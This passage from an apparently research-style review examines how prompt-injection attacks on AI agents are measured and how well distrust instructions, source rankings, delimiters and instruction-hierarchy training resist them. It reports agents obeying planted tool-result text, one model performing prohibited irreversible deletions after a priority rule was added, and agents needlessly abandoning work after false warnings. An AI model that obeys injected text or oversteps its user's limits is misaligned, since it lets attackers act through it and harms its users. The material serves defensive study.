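Evaluators can count a success when the agent requests a harmful action or only when the action takes effect. Zhang and colleagues recorded both for two defenses that check tool calls before they run. Under these defenses, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together made 173 harmful calls. Of these, 144 took effect and the defenses blocked 11. The other 18 presumably failed for other reasons, such as a malformed request. Counting requests gives a total 20% higher than counting completed actions.

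Completed actions are the better measure of damage, but attempts better show whether a model honors a stated trust boundary, because an agent that requests the harmful call has already let an unauthorized source decide what it does. Shah's LogJack can only measure attempts, since its harness never runs the commands.

A score may also describe more than one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction. When a safety classifier blocks a request and passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, the test includes that model's response. This is a sensible way to test a product, but the score doesn't measure Fable 5.1 alone.

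### LLM judges and programmed checks

For INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. Programmed checks looked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's address. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the agent's reasoning and actions and was instructed to count even partial compliance. The average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks.

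The two methods disagree much more about some models. Attacks on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 29.9% of the time according to the judge and 16.2% according to the checks, compared with 12.6% and 19.6% for GPT-5.4. Llama therefore looks more than twice as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 according to the judge, but slightly less vulnerable according to the checks. Llama probably often adopted the attacker's goal but couldn't carry it out, since it completed only 17.5% of the users' own tasks even without an attack.

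Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 disagreements between the judge and the checks. When only the judge recorded a success, the agent had usually begun to act on the planted text but had not produced the evidence the checks required. When only the checks recorded a success, an ordinary action such as writing a file had usually happened to match their pattern. Applying the same checks to runs without an attack would show how common these coincidences are.

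To find out how reliable the judge was, three people labeled a sample of 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The people labeled 27.9% of the runs compromised, and the judge labeled 23.7%. If both had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.279 × 0.237 + 0.721 × 0.763, or about 62% of runs. They agreed on about 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.53. A judge that answered "not compromised" every time would have had a kappa of zero, yet its agreement with the people would have been 72%, only about 10 points lower.

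A committee of three judges from different companies, deciding by majority vote, reached a kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus, compared with 0.85 among the human annotators themselves. Comparing the single judge with the committee is somewhat unfair to the single judge, because 100 of the 219 runs came from those on which the committee's members had disagreed. Still, the single judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that people labeled as compromised, and it produced all the judge-based rates in the main results.

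That doesn't necessarily mean 19.6% is too low. On a separate sample of 2,996 runs, the success rate was 19.5% as measured by the single judge and 17.6% as measured by the committee, so the single judge may have overcounted there.

Errors in both directions also make defenses look weaker than they are. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge detects a share *s* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other runs, it will report a rate of

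*sa* + *f*(1 − *a*).

In the human study, *s* was 0.60 and *f* was about 0.09. With those error rates, a distrust instruction that cut the true success rate by 20 points would appear to cut it by only about 10. The instruction could also change the error rates, for example by making agents write more about the planted text.

Zhang and colleagues used their LLM judge much more narrowly. Code checks amounts, recipients and other exact values. If the harm is in text the agent wrote, the judge is given only that passage and answers one yes-or-no question three times, and the majority answer counts. People checked 178 of the resulting scores and agreed with 173. This method works because each case defines the harmful outcome precisely, but it can miss harm elsewhere in the run.

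### Runs that end early

INFUSE caps spending at $1 to $3 per run, depending on the task, and counts a run as a failed attack if the agent reaches the cap before acting on the planted text. The cap cut short Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, which is why it had the lowest judge-based attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%.

The other scores also give reason for doubt. Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5% of the tasks that contained no attack, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75%. The programmed checks measured a higher attack success rate for Sonnet (11.4%) than for Haiku (8.6%).

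Evaluators can show how much unfinished runs matter by reporting the success rate as a range instead of a single figure. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 100 runs and another 40 end early without a success, the rate would have been somewhere between 3% and 43% had every run finished.

### Followed, resisted or never mentioned

Attacks can fail for very different reasons, which Zhang and colleagues' labels help to separate. Their LLM judge first checks the agent's action. If the harmful result appears there, the judge assigns the label "followed", regardless of the agent's reasoning. If it doesn't, the judge uses the reasoning to choose between "resisted" and "no observable engagement".

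The judge also records why the agent resisted. Each model cited the user's designated source in about 99% of the runs where it resisted. Sonnet 4.5 also called the injected text manipulative in 43% of its resisted runs, and GLM-5 did so in 18%.

These labels are especially useful for a simple defense that repeats the user's request after every tool result:

| Model | User's request repeated | Followed | Resisted | No observable engagement |
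|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | No | 12.9% | 25.1% | 61.5% |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 9.3% | 20.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 12.0% | 44.3% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 5.4% | 23.3% | 71.0% |

With the reminder, both models followed the planted text less often, but they also resisted it less often and flagged less manipulation. The reminder seems to have kept them on task without making them more alert to manipulation. With delimiters around tool results, Sonnet also followed the text less often (9.0%), but it resisted slightly more often (47.7%).

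A lower attack success rate is good evidence that the agent honored the boundary more often, if "honored the boundary" means only that it decided as the authorized source would. But the rate can't show whether the agent recognized when a source had exceeded its authority. An agent that resisted attacks only by staying focused on its task might still follow a false repair step that looked like part of the task.

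### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The formula's prediction can be far from the observed success rate. For 87 of their cases, Zhang and colleagues had three differently worded plain requests for the same harmful outcome, and they ran each once per model. A single request succeeded in 14.8% of cases, averaged over the five models. The formula predicts that at least one of three would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.148)^3, or about 38%, of cases, but the observed figure was 24.8%.

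The formula overestimates because some cases are much harder than others. If attacks always succeeded in 14.8% of cases and never in the rest, a second and third attempt would add nothing. The observed figures would fit a mix in which 28% of cases are vulnerable and each attempt works 54% of the time in those cases and never in the others. Ten attempts would then succeed in about 28% of cases, whereas the formula predicts 80%. Real cases surely vary more gradually, but an attacker who keeps making the same demand gets diminishing returns.

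Changing the argument helps the attacker more. Three texts drawn at random from the other types, such as false rules and false facts, succeeded at least once in 33.3% of the same cases. With up to 18 texts per case, attacks succeeded at least once in 51 of the 90 cases for the average model, and in 77 cases against at least one of the five models. The same experiment can therefore be reported as a success rate of 17% of runs, 57% of cases for the average model, or 86% of cases if success against any one model counts.

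An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated, because a model's output varies between runs. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of this on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The test covered attacks with five different goals, and average success rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The average weights all five goals equally, although one was to send a harmless email and another was to download and run a malicious script.

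VentureBeat reported Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 over up to 200 attempts. When the agent used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

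The formula better suits an attacker who tries many unrelated targets once each, such as by sending the same false error report to thousands of projects. The average success rate already reflects how much those targets vary. It can still mislead if most of them run the same model, because the attack may then succeed against all of those targets or none.

Competition results need particular care because entrants revise their attacks as they go. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, which CAISI helped to analyze, 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If entrants spread their attempts evenly across the models, that would be about 100 successful attacks. The attempts also include early drafts that an attacker would discard, so a finished attack could work far more often than 0.5% of the time.

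### Uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues' 7,165 undefended runs come from only 90 cases, so they aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of about 16.2% to 17.9% around the 17.0% estimate, which is probably too narrow.

To resample whole cases, as Zhang and colleagues did, a computer draws 90 cases at random from the original 90, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of each drawn case's runs and recalculates the success rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results spans 13.3% to 21.1%. This interval is more than four times as wide as one that treats every run as independent, and about as wide as 350 independent runs would give. Someone testing a distrust instruction would therefore learn more from new cases than from more wordings of the same ones.

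Testing the same cases with and without a defense recovers much of the lost precision. Adding delimiters lowered the average success rate by 1.4 points, and the separate intervals for the two conditions overlap almost entirely. But when Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference within each resample, its interval was −2.3 to −0.6 points. The effect is small but probably real for cases like these. Resampling doesn't capture variation between repeated runs, because the researchers ran each text only once per model in each condition.

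An attack success rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in 20. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but a developer with thousands of users shouldn't treat it as zero risk. The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tested ones.

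### Task success

The strictest defense that Zhang and colleagues tested lets an agent take important values, such as a recipient or an amount, only from trusted fields. In their adaptation, attack success fell to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of their tasks when nobody was attacking them, compared with 95.3% without the defense.

Refusals can also cause the user's task to fail. In an earlier set of INFUSE runs, the judge labeled 100 as refusals, and the user's task failed in 98 of them. Some agents had stopped because they believed a fake business rule in the planted text, and stopping them may have been the attacker's goal.

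Evaluators therefore need to report task success both with and without an attack. The unattacked rate shows how much a defense reduces task success in normal use, and the attacked rate shows how much the planted text still disrupts the task. Even with the attack success rate, these figures don't show how often the agent completes the task and avoids the attack. GPT-5's task success under attack in INFUSE (94.3%) and its attack success rate (26.3%) add up to more than 100%, so in at least 20.6% of runs it must have completed the task and also followed the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' undefended runs, the agents completed the task and avoided the attack somewhere between 67% and 83% of the time. Evaluators already score both outcomes for every run, so they could replace that range with an exact figure by counting the runs in which the agent completed the task and avoided the attack.

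## Experiments that add a distrust instruction and measure the change

Several teams have run the comparison missing from Tenet's account, giving the same models the same planted text with and without a written warning. The warning usually helps, but how much varies widely. It cut successful attacks on one model by about 95% in one task, but did not reduce them when the layout was slightly different. Most of these instructions leave the agent free to do its job, unlike LogJack's report-only prompt, which banned repairs.

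### A ranking of sources in the system prompt

In the most informative of these tests, Zhang and colleagues added a ranking of sources to the system prompt and reran their Amazon benchmark. They tested each of the five models on the same 1,433 planted texts once per condition.

One version of the ranking is the same in all three simulated workplaces. It puts system configuration above the user's instructions, and both above tool outputs. It also includes a warning that tool outputs mix useful data with unreliable content, and a rule against actions requested only in a tool output. The other version is specific to each workplace and consists of the list of who is authoritative on what, with a reason for each entry. It also names the company and describes the agent's role.

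Mean attack success fell from 17.0% with no ranking to 12.8% with the generic ranking and 8.9% with the specific one. These are drops of 4.2 and 8.1 percentage points, or 25% and 48% of the original rate. Over all 7,165 attacked runs, the specific ranking eliminated about 580 of 1,221 successes.

| Model | No ranking | Generic ranking | Specific ranking | Relative reduction (generic, specific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
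| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 20.7% | 17.1% | 11%, 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 32%, 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 12.9% | 7.8% | 26%, 55% |
| GLM-5 | 12.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 14%, 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 52%, 75% |
| Mean | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 25%, 48% |

DeepSeek, the most vulnerable model, benefited least in relative terms. Even with the specific ranking, attacks on it succeeded more often than attacks on Sonnet 4.5 with no ranking, so a developer choosing between these two would gain more from switching models than from writing the instruction. But a resistant model doesn't necessarily benefit much from a ranking. GLM-5 was nearly as resistant as Sonnet 4.5 without one, and the generic ranking cut its attack success rate by only 1.8 points.

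Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the two rankings, but they do for repeating the user's request after every tool result, which lowered attack success by 6.6 points (interval 5.1 to 8.3). If the rankings' effects are about as precise, even the generic ranking's 4.2-point effect is well above zero. That counts against Tenet's claim if Tenet means that such instructions have no effect, though an attack success rate of 8.9% is still far from safe.

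### Requests and false facts

The rankings worked better against planted requests than against planted false statements. The same table compares them with two other changes to the prompt: putting delimiters around tool results and repeating the user's request.

| Condition | All attacks | Plain requests | False rules | False facts | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 17.0% | 15.0% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
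| Tool text marked | 15.6% | 12.7% | 19.0% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| User's request repeated | 10.4% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| Generic ranking | 12.8% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 99.6% |
| Specific ranking | 8.9% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 11.6% | 99.3% |

The generic ranking removed a third of the successful requests but less than a fifth of the successful false facts. The specific ranking removed 52% of the successful requests and 38% of the successful false facts.

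The disputed refund suggests why. The rule against following requests that appear only in a tool output covers a buyer who asks for a larger refund, but not one who merely misstates the authorized amount. The order record that would expose the lie also reaches the agent as a tool result, so a ranking that puts all tool results last gives the agent little reason to prefer the record to the buyer's evidence. The generic version adds that the system's authoritative state generally carries more weight, but the agent has to work out which text counts as that state. The specific version ranks platform-verified data above the parties' claims.

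The pattern isn't uniform, however. The specific ranking worked best against text that misinterprets a recorded value, cutting its success rate from 12.4% to 5.5%, while the generic ranking cut it only to 10.2%. The generic ranking's effect also differed by model. With it, GLM-5's rate for plain requests fell from 12.2% to 7.3%, but its rate for false facts rose slightly, from 15.0% to 16.2%. For DeepSeek, it reduced the success rate of false facts more than that of requests.

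Repeating the user's request worked better than the generic ranking on all five models, even though the repetition contains no warning. It also worked better than the specific ranking against plain requests. It was least effective against false facts, probably because they don't draw the agent away from its task.

Marking tool text with delimiters barely helped, and it did not help at all against false facts. It may also have made GLM-5 more vulnerable. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues labeled in detail, GLM-5 followed misinterpretations of a recorded value 7.1% of the time without the delimiters and 18.6% of the time with them.

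The false-fact and false-rule columns are more relevant to vendor advice. With the specific ranking, both kinds of text still succeeded in about 11% of runs.

### What the ranking was compared with

Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may overstate how well such prompts work elsewhere. They built each case around a conflict between sources and decided in advance which source should take priority. The rankings state that principle in the system prompt, and the specific version names the sources that take priority. A developer in a real deployment doesn't know which conflicts an attacker will create, and a list that omits one may not help the agent resolve it. Zhang and colleagues put the rankings in an appendix for this reason.

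The baseline also complicates the comparison because the undefended agent had no system message, whereas most deployed agents have one. Some of the improvement could come from telling the agent that it resolves disputes for a marketplace, rather than from the ranking. The marking condition also added a system message, yet success fell by only 1.4 points, so merely having a system message probably doesn't account for the generic ranking's effect. The specific ranking's extra benefit is harder to attribute because nobody tested its description of the agent's role without the list of sources.

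The baseline, which had no system message, may have handicapped Kimi K2.5 in particular. Without any attack, Kimi completed 79 of 90 tasks in the baseline and all 90 with either ranking. But it also completed 88 when the harness repeated the user's request without adding a system message, so the missing message can't fully explain the lower baseline score.

The user had already given the baseline agents a trust boundary. Every request either fixes the disputed decision or names the record that settles it, so the 17.0% comes from agents that already had this guidance. The rankings therefore measure the effect of adding a second statement. A developer who asks an agent to fix the open Sentry errors usually doesn't provide the first one. A ranking might then have a larger effect because the agent starts with less guidance, or a smaller one because the agent may have no better record to consult.

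Neither ranking seems to have interfered with normal work, but the tasks don't include the hardest cases for a ban on outside instructions, such as installing software from a vendor's guide.

### The larger drop in INFUSE

Nguyen and colleagues measured a much larger effect in INFUSE, their benchmark of command-line agents. They put the user's task in brackets and told the agent to follow only the bracketed text and ignore instructions in files, terminal output or other data from its environment. The harness repeated a short reminder after every tool result. Average attack success across five models, as scored by their LLM judge, fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, a drop of 43.9 points, or 75%.

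This defense combines a distrust instruction with brackets and constant repetition. It is stronger than a warning that appears once in the system prompt, and the result doesn't show how effective the warning would be without the repetition.

The test also used a deliberately vulnerable subset of the benchmark: 20 of the 56 attacks and up to ten tasks on which attacks often succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that a defense's effect can only be measured where undefended agents fail. This is a sensible way to compare defenses with a limited number of runs, but it inflates the drop in percentage points. Across the whole benchmark and all 19 models, attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time, so no instruction could lower that rate by 43.9 points. If the 75% relative reduction carried over, the rate would fall to about 5%, a drop of about 15 points.

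It is unknown whether the result would carry over to other tasks. The tasks where attacks succeed most easily may be those where agents obey any instruction they find, which is the behavior the warning prohibits. Successful attacks on the other tasks might depend more on deception and be harder to prevent. The 20 attacks also include none of the benchmark's data-theft scenarios, so the experiment did not directly test whether the warning prevents password theft.

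Selecting tasks with high attack success can also exaggerate a defense's effect because some tasks may have qualified by luck. Attacks on those tasks would succeed less often in a second test even without the warning. This is probably a minor problem here because each task's rate came from more than 500 attacked runs.

The warning may also have been more effective than it looked, because three of the five models were tested on all ten tasks without it but on only seven with it. Attacks tended to succeed more often on those seven tasks, where the average success rate across the benchmark was 43%, compared with 22% for the other three.

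The warning's effect on the user's own task varied widely by model. Task success rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The increases may have come from agents no longer abandoning the user's task for the attacker's. The repeated reminders may have confused Gemma, or it may have ignored instructions that it needed. Delimiters lowered its task success by a similar 18.3 points. All of these runs contained attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran unattacked tasks only without defenses, so they did not measure how the warning affects task success in ordinary use.

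### Three benchmarks compared

In NetInjectBench, the test of network maintenance agents, Shayoni and colleagues found that their three small models took an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacked runs with no defense and in 25.6% with a written safety instruction. The share of runs in which the agent chose a useful action rose from 16.7% to 72.7%, so the instruction did not just make the agents stop acting.

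The relative merits of warning an agent and marking its tool results differ across the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No defense | Written instruction | Marked tool text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% | 12.8% generic, 8.9% specific | 15.6% |
| INFUSE, vulnerable subset, by Nguyen and colleagues | 58.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| NetInjectBench, by Shayoni and colleagues | 82.5% | 25.6% | 18.3% |

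Marking removed 8% of successful attacks in the Amazon benchmark, 56% in INFUSE and 78% in NetInjectBench, where it worked better than the written instruction. But the methods differed, and INFUSE followed every marked result with a sentence telling the agent not to obey instructions from untrusted data, so its marking was partly a distrust instruction.

The attacks probably explain some of the difference. INFUSE mostly plants orders to do something other than the user's task, so a rule against following outside orders fits them well. The Amazon attacks change a decision the agent has to make anyway. But the Amazon models resisted plain requests fairly well even without a ranking, and the generic version removed only a third of the remaining successes. Differences between the models and prompts must therefore also matter.

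All three benchmarks used planted texts written without knowledge of the specific warning, and adaptive attacks usually regain much of the success that a prompt-only defense removes.

### Warnings tested against tailored attacks

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, a study for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers rather than agents that carry out tasks. The untrusted text is the answer being graded, and an attack succeeds if a worthless answer gets a good grade. Gros and Gleave ran a separate search for attacks against each version of the prompt.

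The seven models had three tasks: deciding whether a math answer matched the correct one, rating an answer from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. The researchers put the answer either in the user's message or in what they call a mock tool call, which presents it as the result of a tool call the model never made. They expected mock tool calls to help because AI companies generally rank tool results as the least trusted kind of text.

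The experiment tested both layouts with and without a distrust warning. The warning told the model that the answer might contain adversarial text, which it should evaluate without following any instructions in it. For mock tool calls, the tool's description contained a similar warning.

For each combination of task, model and prompt, an attacking model drafted a text, received its success rate on 20 questions and revised it over seven rounds. The warning was therefore tested against attacks developed to overcome it. Gros and Gleave repeated this search 18 times with different attacking models and random seeds, then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

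Adding a distrust instruction often made no detectable difference. In 42 comparisons with and without the instruction, attack success was clearly lower with it in seven, clearly higher in three and not clearly different in 32. If the instruction never had an effect, chance would still produce about two clear differences in 42. But many of the 32 inconclusive results are weak evidence of no effect. Some intervals are more than 30 points wide, and in the pairwise task most attacks failed even without the instruction, which left little room for improvement.

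The math task shows how much the result depends on the model and layout:

| Model | User's message, no warning | User's message, warning | Tool result, no warning | Tool result, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
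| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

With the warning, GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack when the answer was in the user's message, but the warning had no effect when the same kind of text arrived as a tool result. Agents receive outside text as tool results, so a developer who tested a warning only on text in the user's message could greatly overestimate how well it works. For Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, the warning helped more with tool results than with the user's message. Averaged over the seven models, it lowered attack success by 15 points in the user's message and 17 points in tool results, but most of the reduction in tool results came from Sonnet and Gemma.

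Mock tool calls also failed as a defense. They clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons with ordinary layouts and clearly lowered it in one. Gros and Gleave suggest that models may learn to believe tool results because tools are usually right in training examples, even though developers rank tool results last. Many successful texts claimed that the answer had already passed a check, which a real tool might well report. If this explanation is correct, models would also tend to believe a false error report, which would make distrust instructions less likely to work.

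### Two results that changed on closer inspection

The warning seemed to do harm in three comparisons, all from the rating task with the answer to be rated in a tool result. For example, attack success against Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82% to 91% with the warning. But the scoring program took the first rating it found in the model's output, so a model that quoted a planted rating of 10 and then gave the answer a 1 would count as fooled.

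Gros and Gleave repeated the attack search and the scoring with a program that took the last rating instead. Attacks then succeeded against Sonnet 21% of the time without the warning and close to 0% with it. Attacks on Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, the other two models that had seemed to do worse with the warning, also succeeded less often with it. The apparent harm was therefore probably a scoring error, perhaps because warned models were more likely to quote the attack while rejecting it. Haiku's results are doubtful under either program because it often wrote its ratings in the wrong format.

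The warning's small effect on GPT-5.4 mini in math may depend on how much the model reasons before answering. In the main test, the model used no extended reasoning, and the warning reduced attack success in tool results only from 97% to 94%. When Gros and Gleave replayed the same attacks with a medium level of reasoning, success was 27% without the warning and 8% with it. They hadn't developed these attacks against the reasoning version, so attacks developed against it might succeed more often. Still, the replay suggests that a model may need to reason before it can use a warning, which matters because many agents now reason before they act.

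The warning also suits grading better than agent work, because a grader can obey a complete ban on following anything in the answer and still do its job. With the warning, all seven models still graded honest math answers with 100% accuracy. A coding agent reading a setup guide has to follow some of its instructions to finish the task, so it can't obey the same ban.

### When there is nothing better to trust

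*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tests agents that store notes from earlier work and consult them later. Some of the notes came from an attacker, and the harness labeled each note as trusted or untrusted without preventing the agent from using it. With the labels, attack success was 0% to 1% for four models (Sonnet, Gemini, Haiku and Luna), 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for a Llama model.

Most failures occurred when the agent had to act without a trusted note. In those cases, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used the untrusted note in 566 attempts. Luna used it in 10% of its cases, Terra in 68% and Llama in 99%. Terra did mostly follow the labels when it had a trusted note to use instead.

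A false Sentry report puts an agent in much the same position if the report is the only record of the supposed crash. An average across easier cases, such as Terra's 15%, could hide how the agent behaves in this one. The labels are also more precise than a general warning about tool results because the harness has already marked which notes to trust, while a developer's distrust instruction usually leaves that judgment to the agent.

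### Other null results and side effects

Small and older models often fail to apply a ranking even when the prompt states it plainly. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), which calls an explicit ranking "a bias, not a guarantee", added a rule to the system prompt about whether an agent's memory or its skill files should win when they conflict. Two models responded to the rule. Llama 3.1 8B resolved factual conflicts as the rule required in 52% of runs without it and 41% with it, a difference that could be chance. The rule did affect that model's behavior in other conflicts, where compliance rose from 39% to 65% for formatting and from 77% to 92% for permissions.

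The paper's most worrying result is a side effect of its rule, a general sentence about which source takes precedence. Without the rule, one model usually refused to take irreversible actions that the user's memory prohibited, such as deleting accounts. With it, the model took those actions in most runs, even though the rule didn't mention safety or permissions. A distrust instruction that lowers one source's priority could also weaken any safeguards stored in that source.

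In earlier studies, models also often failed to follow explicit priorities. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested conflicts between system and user messages. GPT-4o had the best average rate of obeying the higher-priority instruction, at 63.8%, even when the prompt emphasized the priority. Without a conflict, the models followed single instructions 75% to 91% of the time. *IHEval* (2025) found that models did better when the higher-priority instruction made the stricter demand and worse when the conflicting one did. Models may therefore follow forceful planted text over a mildly worded warning for reasons unrelated to either one's authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), training models to rank their instructions worked much better than stating the ranking in a system message, although combining the two sometimes worked best.

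Some tests on agents have also had disappointing results. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) added an instruction to ignore directives in tool results, and describes its findings as consistent with earlier benchmarks, in which prompt-based defenses gave limited and uneven protection. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defenses distracted agents and made them easier to hijack. It used Qwen2.5 14B to measure how vulnerable an agent was without defenses. In INFUSE, having the agent's own model paraphrase each tool result raised attack success on the same Qwen model by 4.9 points, although the written warning lowered average attack success across models.

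The wording of a distrust instruction can also determine whether it helps the user or the attacker. Xiao, who planted false warnings to make agents abandon legitimate work, compared two instructions on 15 document tasks. One put caution first, and the other was his instruction to check warnings, used with its source labels.

| Model | Original prompt | Caution first | Check before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
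| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

The figures are the share of tasks completed despite the false warning. Telling agents only to be cautious greatly reduced that share. The instruction to check avoided this drop, but with it DeepSeek completed only three more tasks than with the original prompt, and GPT-5.4 only one more. Xiao also tested whether the instruction to check made agents too willing to proceed when they should have withheld sensitive content. DeepSeek leaked such content in none of seven cases with the original prompt and in one of seven with the instruction to check, while GPT-5.4 leaked nothing with either.

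## Boundaries taught in training and the scores of current models

Many of the models in those experiments had already learned to discount tool results before anyone added a warning. A developer can delete a distrust instruction from the system prompt and measure what changes, but can't delete the training in the same way because it is built into the model's weights. So when a current model resists most injections, its score doesn't show whether anything in the system prompt helped.

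### How hierarchy training works

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The system message ranked highest, followed by the user and then tools, and OpenAI later added a level for developers. Models train on conversations in which two levels conflict and are rewarded for obeying the higher one.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a set of training tasks released by OpenAI, uses a newer version of the method. Each task begins with a simple instruction from a high-ranking source, such as never to reveal a PIN or to answer only in valid JSON, and a short program checks whether a response obeys it. A second model without safety guardrails, the attacker, writes the lower-ranking message. It tries each draft on the current version of the model in training and uses the program's result to revise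 the draft, until it runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the finished conversation several times, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that passed more likely. The attacks get harder over time because the attacker always practices against the latest version.

The tasks are easy on purpose, because if a model failed a difficult calculation during an attack, nobody could tell whether the attack or the arithmetic caused the failure.

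A model could also earn the reward by refusing whenever it saw the word "password". To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

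### When the planted advice doesn't conflict

Guo and colleagues define the ranking with a procedure. It starts with *B*, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the sources in order of rank. For each source, *C* is the set of responses that would satisfy its instructions. If *B* and *C* overlap, the overlap becomes the new *B*. If they don't, *B* stays the same, which means ignoring that source's instructions.

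This works well when a web page tells an agent to reveal a secret that the system prompt protects, but badly for the false Sentry report, where running the planted command appears to be one way of doing what the user asked. The sets overlap, and the rule keeps only the responses that run the command, so an agent that applied this definition perfectly would be hijacked. If the system prompt had banned running commands found in tool results, there would be no overlap and the agent would ignore the command. A distrust instruction can therefore affect even a perfectly trained model, because it creates the conflict that the ranking resolves.

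The companies' written rules for tool content are stricter than this definition. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gave tool outputs no authority unless the user or developer had delegated it to that source. Otherwise, the model was supposed to treat instructions in them as information. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also has the model treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, but says Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. This exception is sensible for everyday coding, but it could also cover the false report, because Sentry is a well-established programming tool and the report gave no clear sign of a fault.

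Training also has to reflect the written rule. The grading program in *IH-Challenge* checks only whether the response obeys the higher-ranking instruction, so a model that also carries out a compatible instruction from a lower-ranking source gets full marks. Fisher's experiment suggests that this gap matters, since models followed planted instructions far more often when they could still answer the user.

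### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues used these tasks to train GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared it with the original. Its average score on 16 tests of obeying the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the individual results were:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injections and conflicts between sources) | 88% | 91% |
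| Conflicts between system message and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system message and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Win rate in chat against the older OpenAI model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The system messages in the two injection tests were the same before and after training, so training alone produced those gains. Why one gain was 56 points and the other only three is less clear. The larger gain was on a fixed set of attacks that tried to make agents do harm, such as sending malicious emails. Because that test is internal, outsiders can't check how closely it resembles the training.

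Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on the types of tasks used in training. Those who succeeded against a given model and task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked each response, the attackers succeeded in 7.1% of assignments. An attacking model that practiced against the trained model became steadily better at breaking it.

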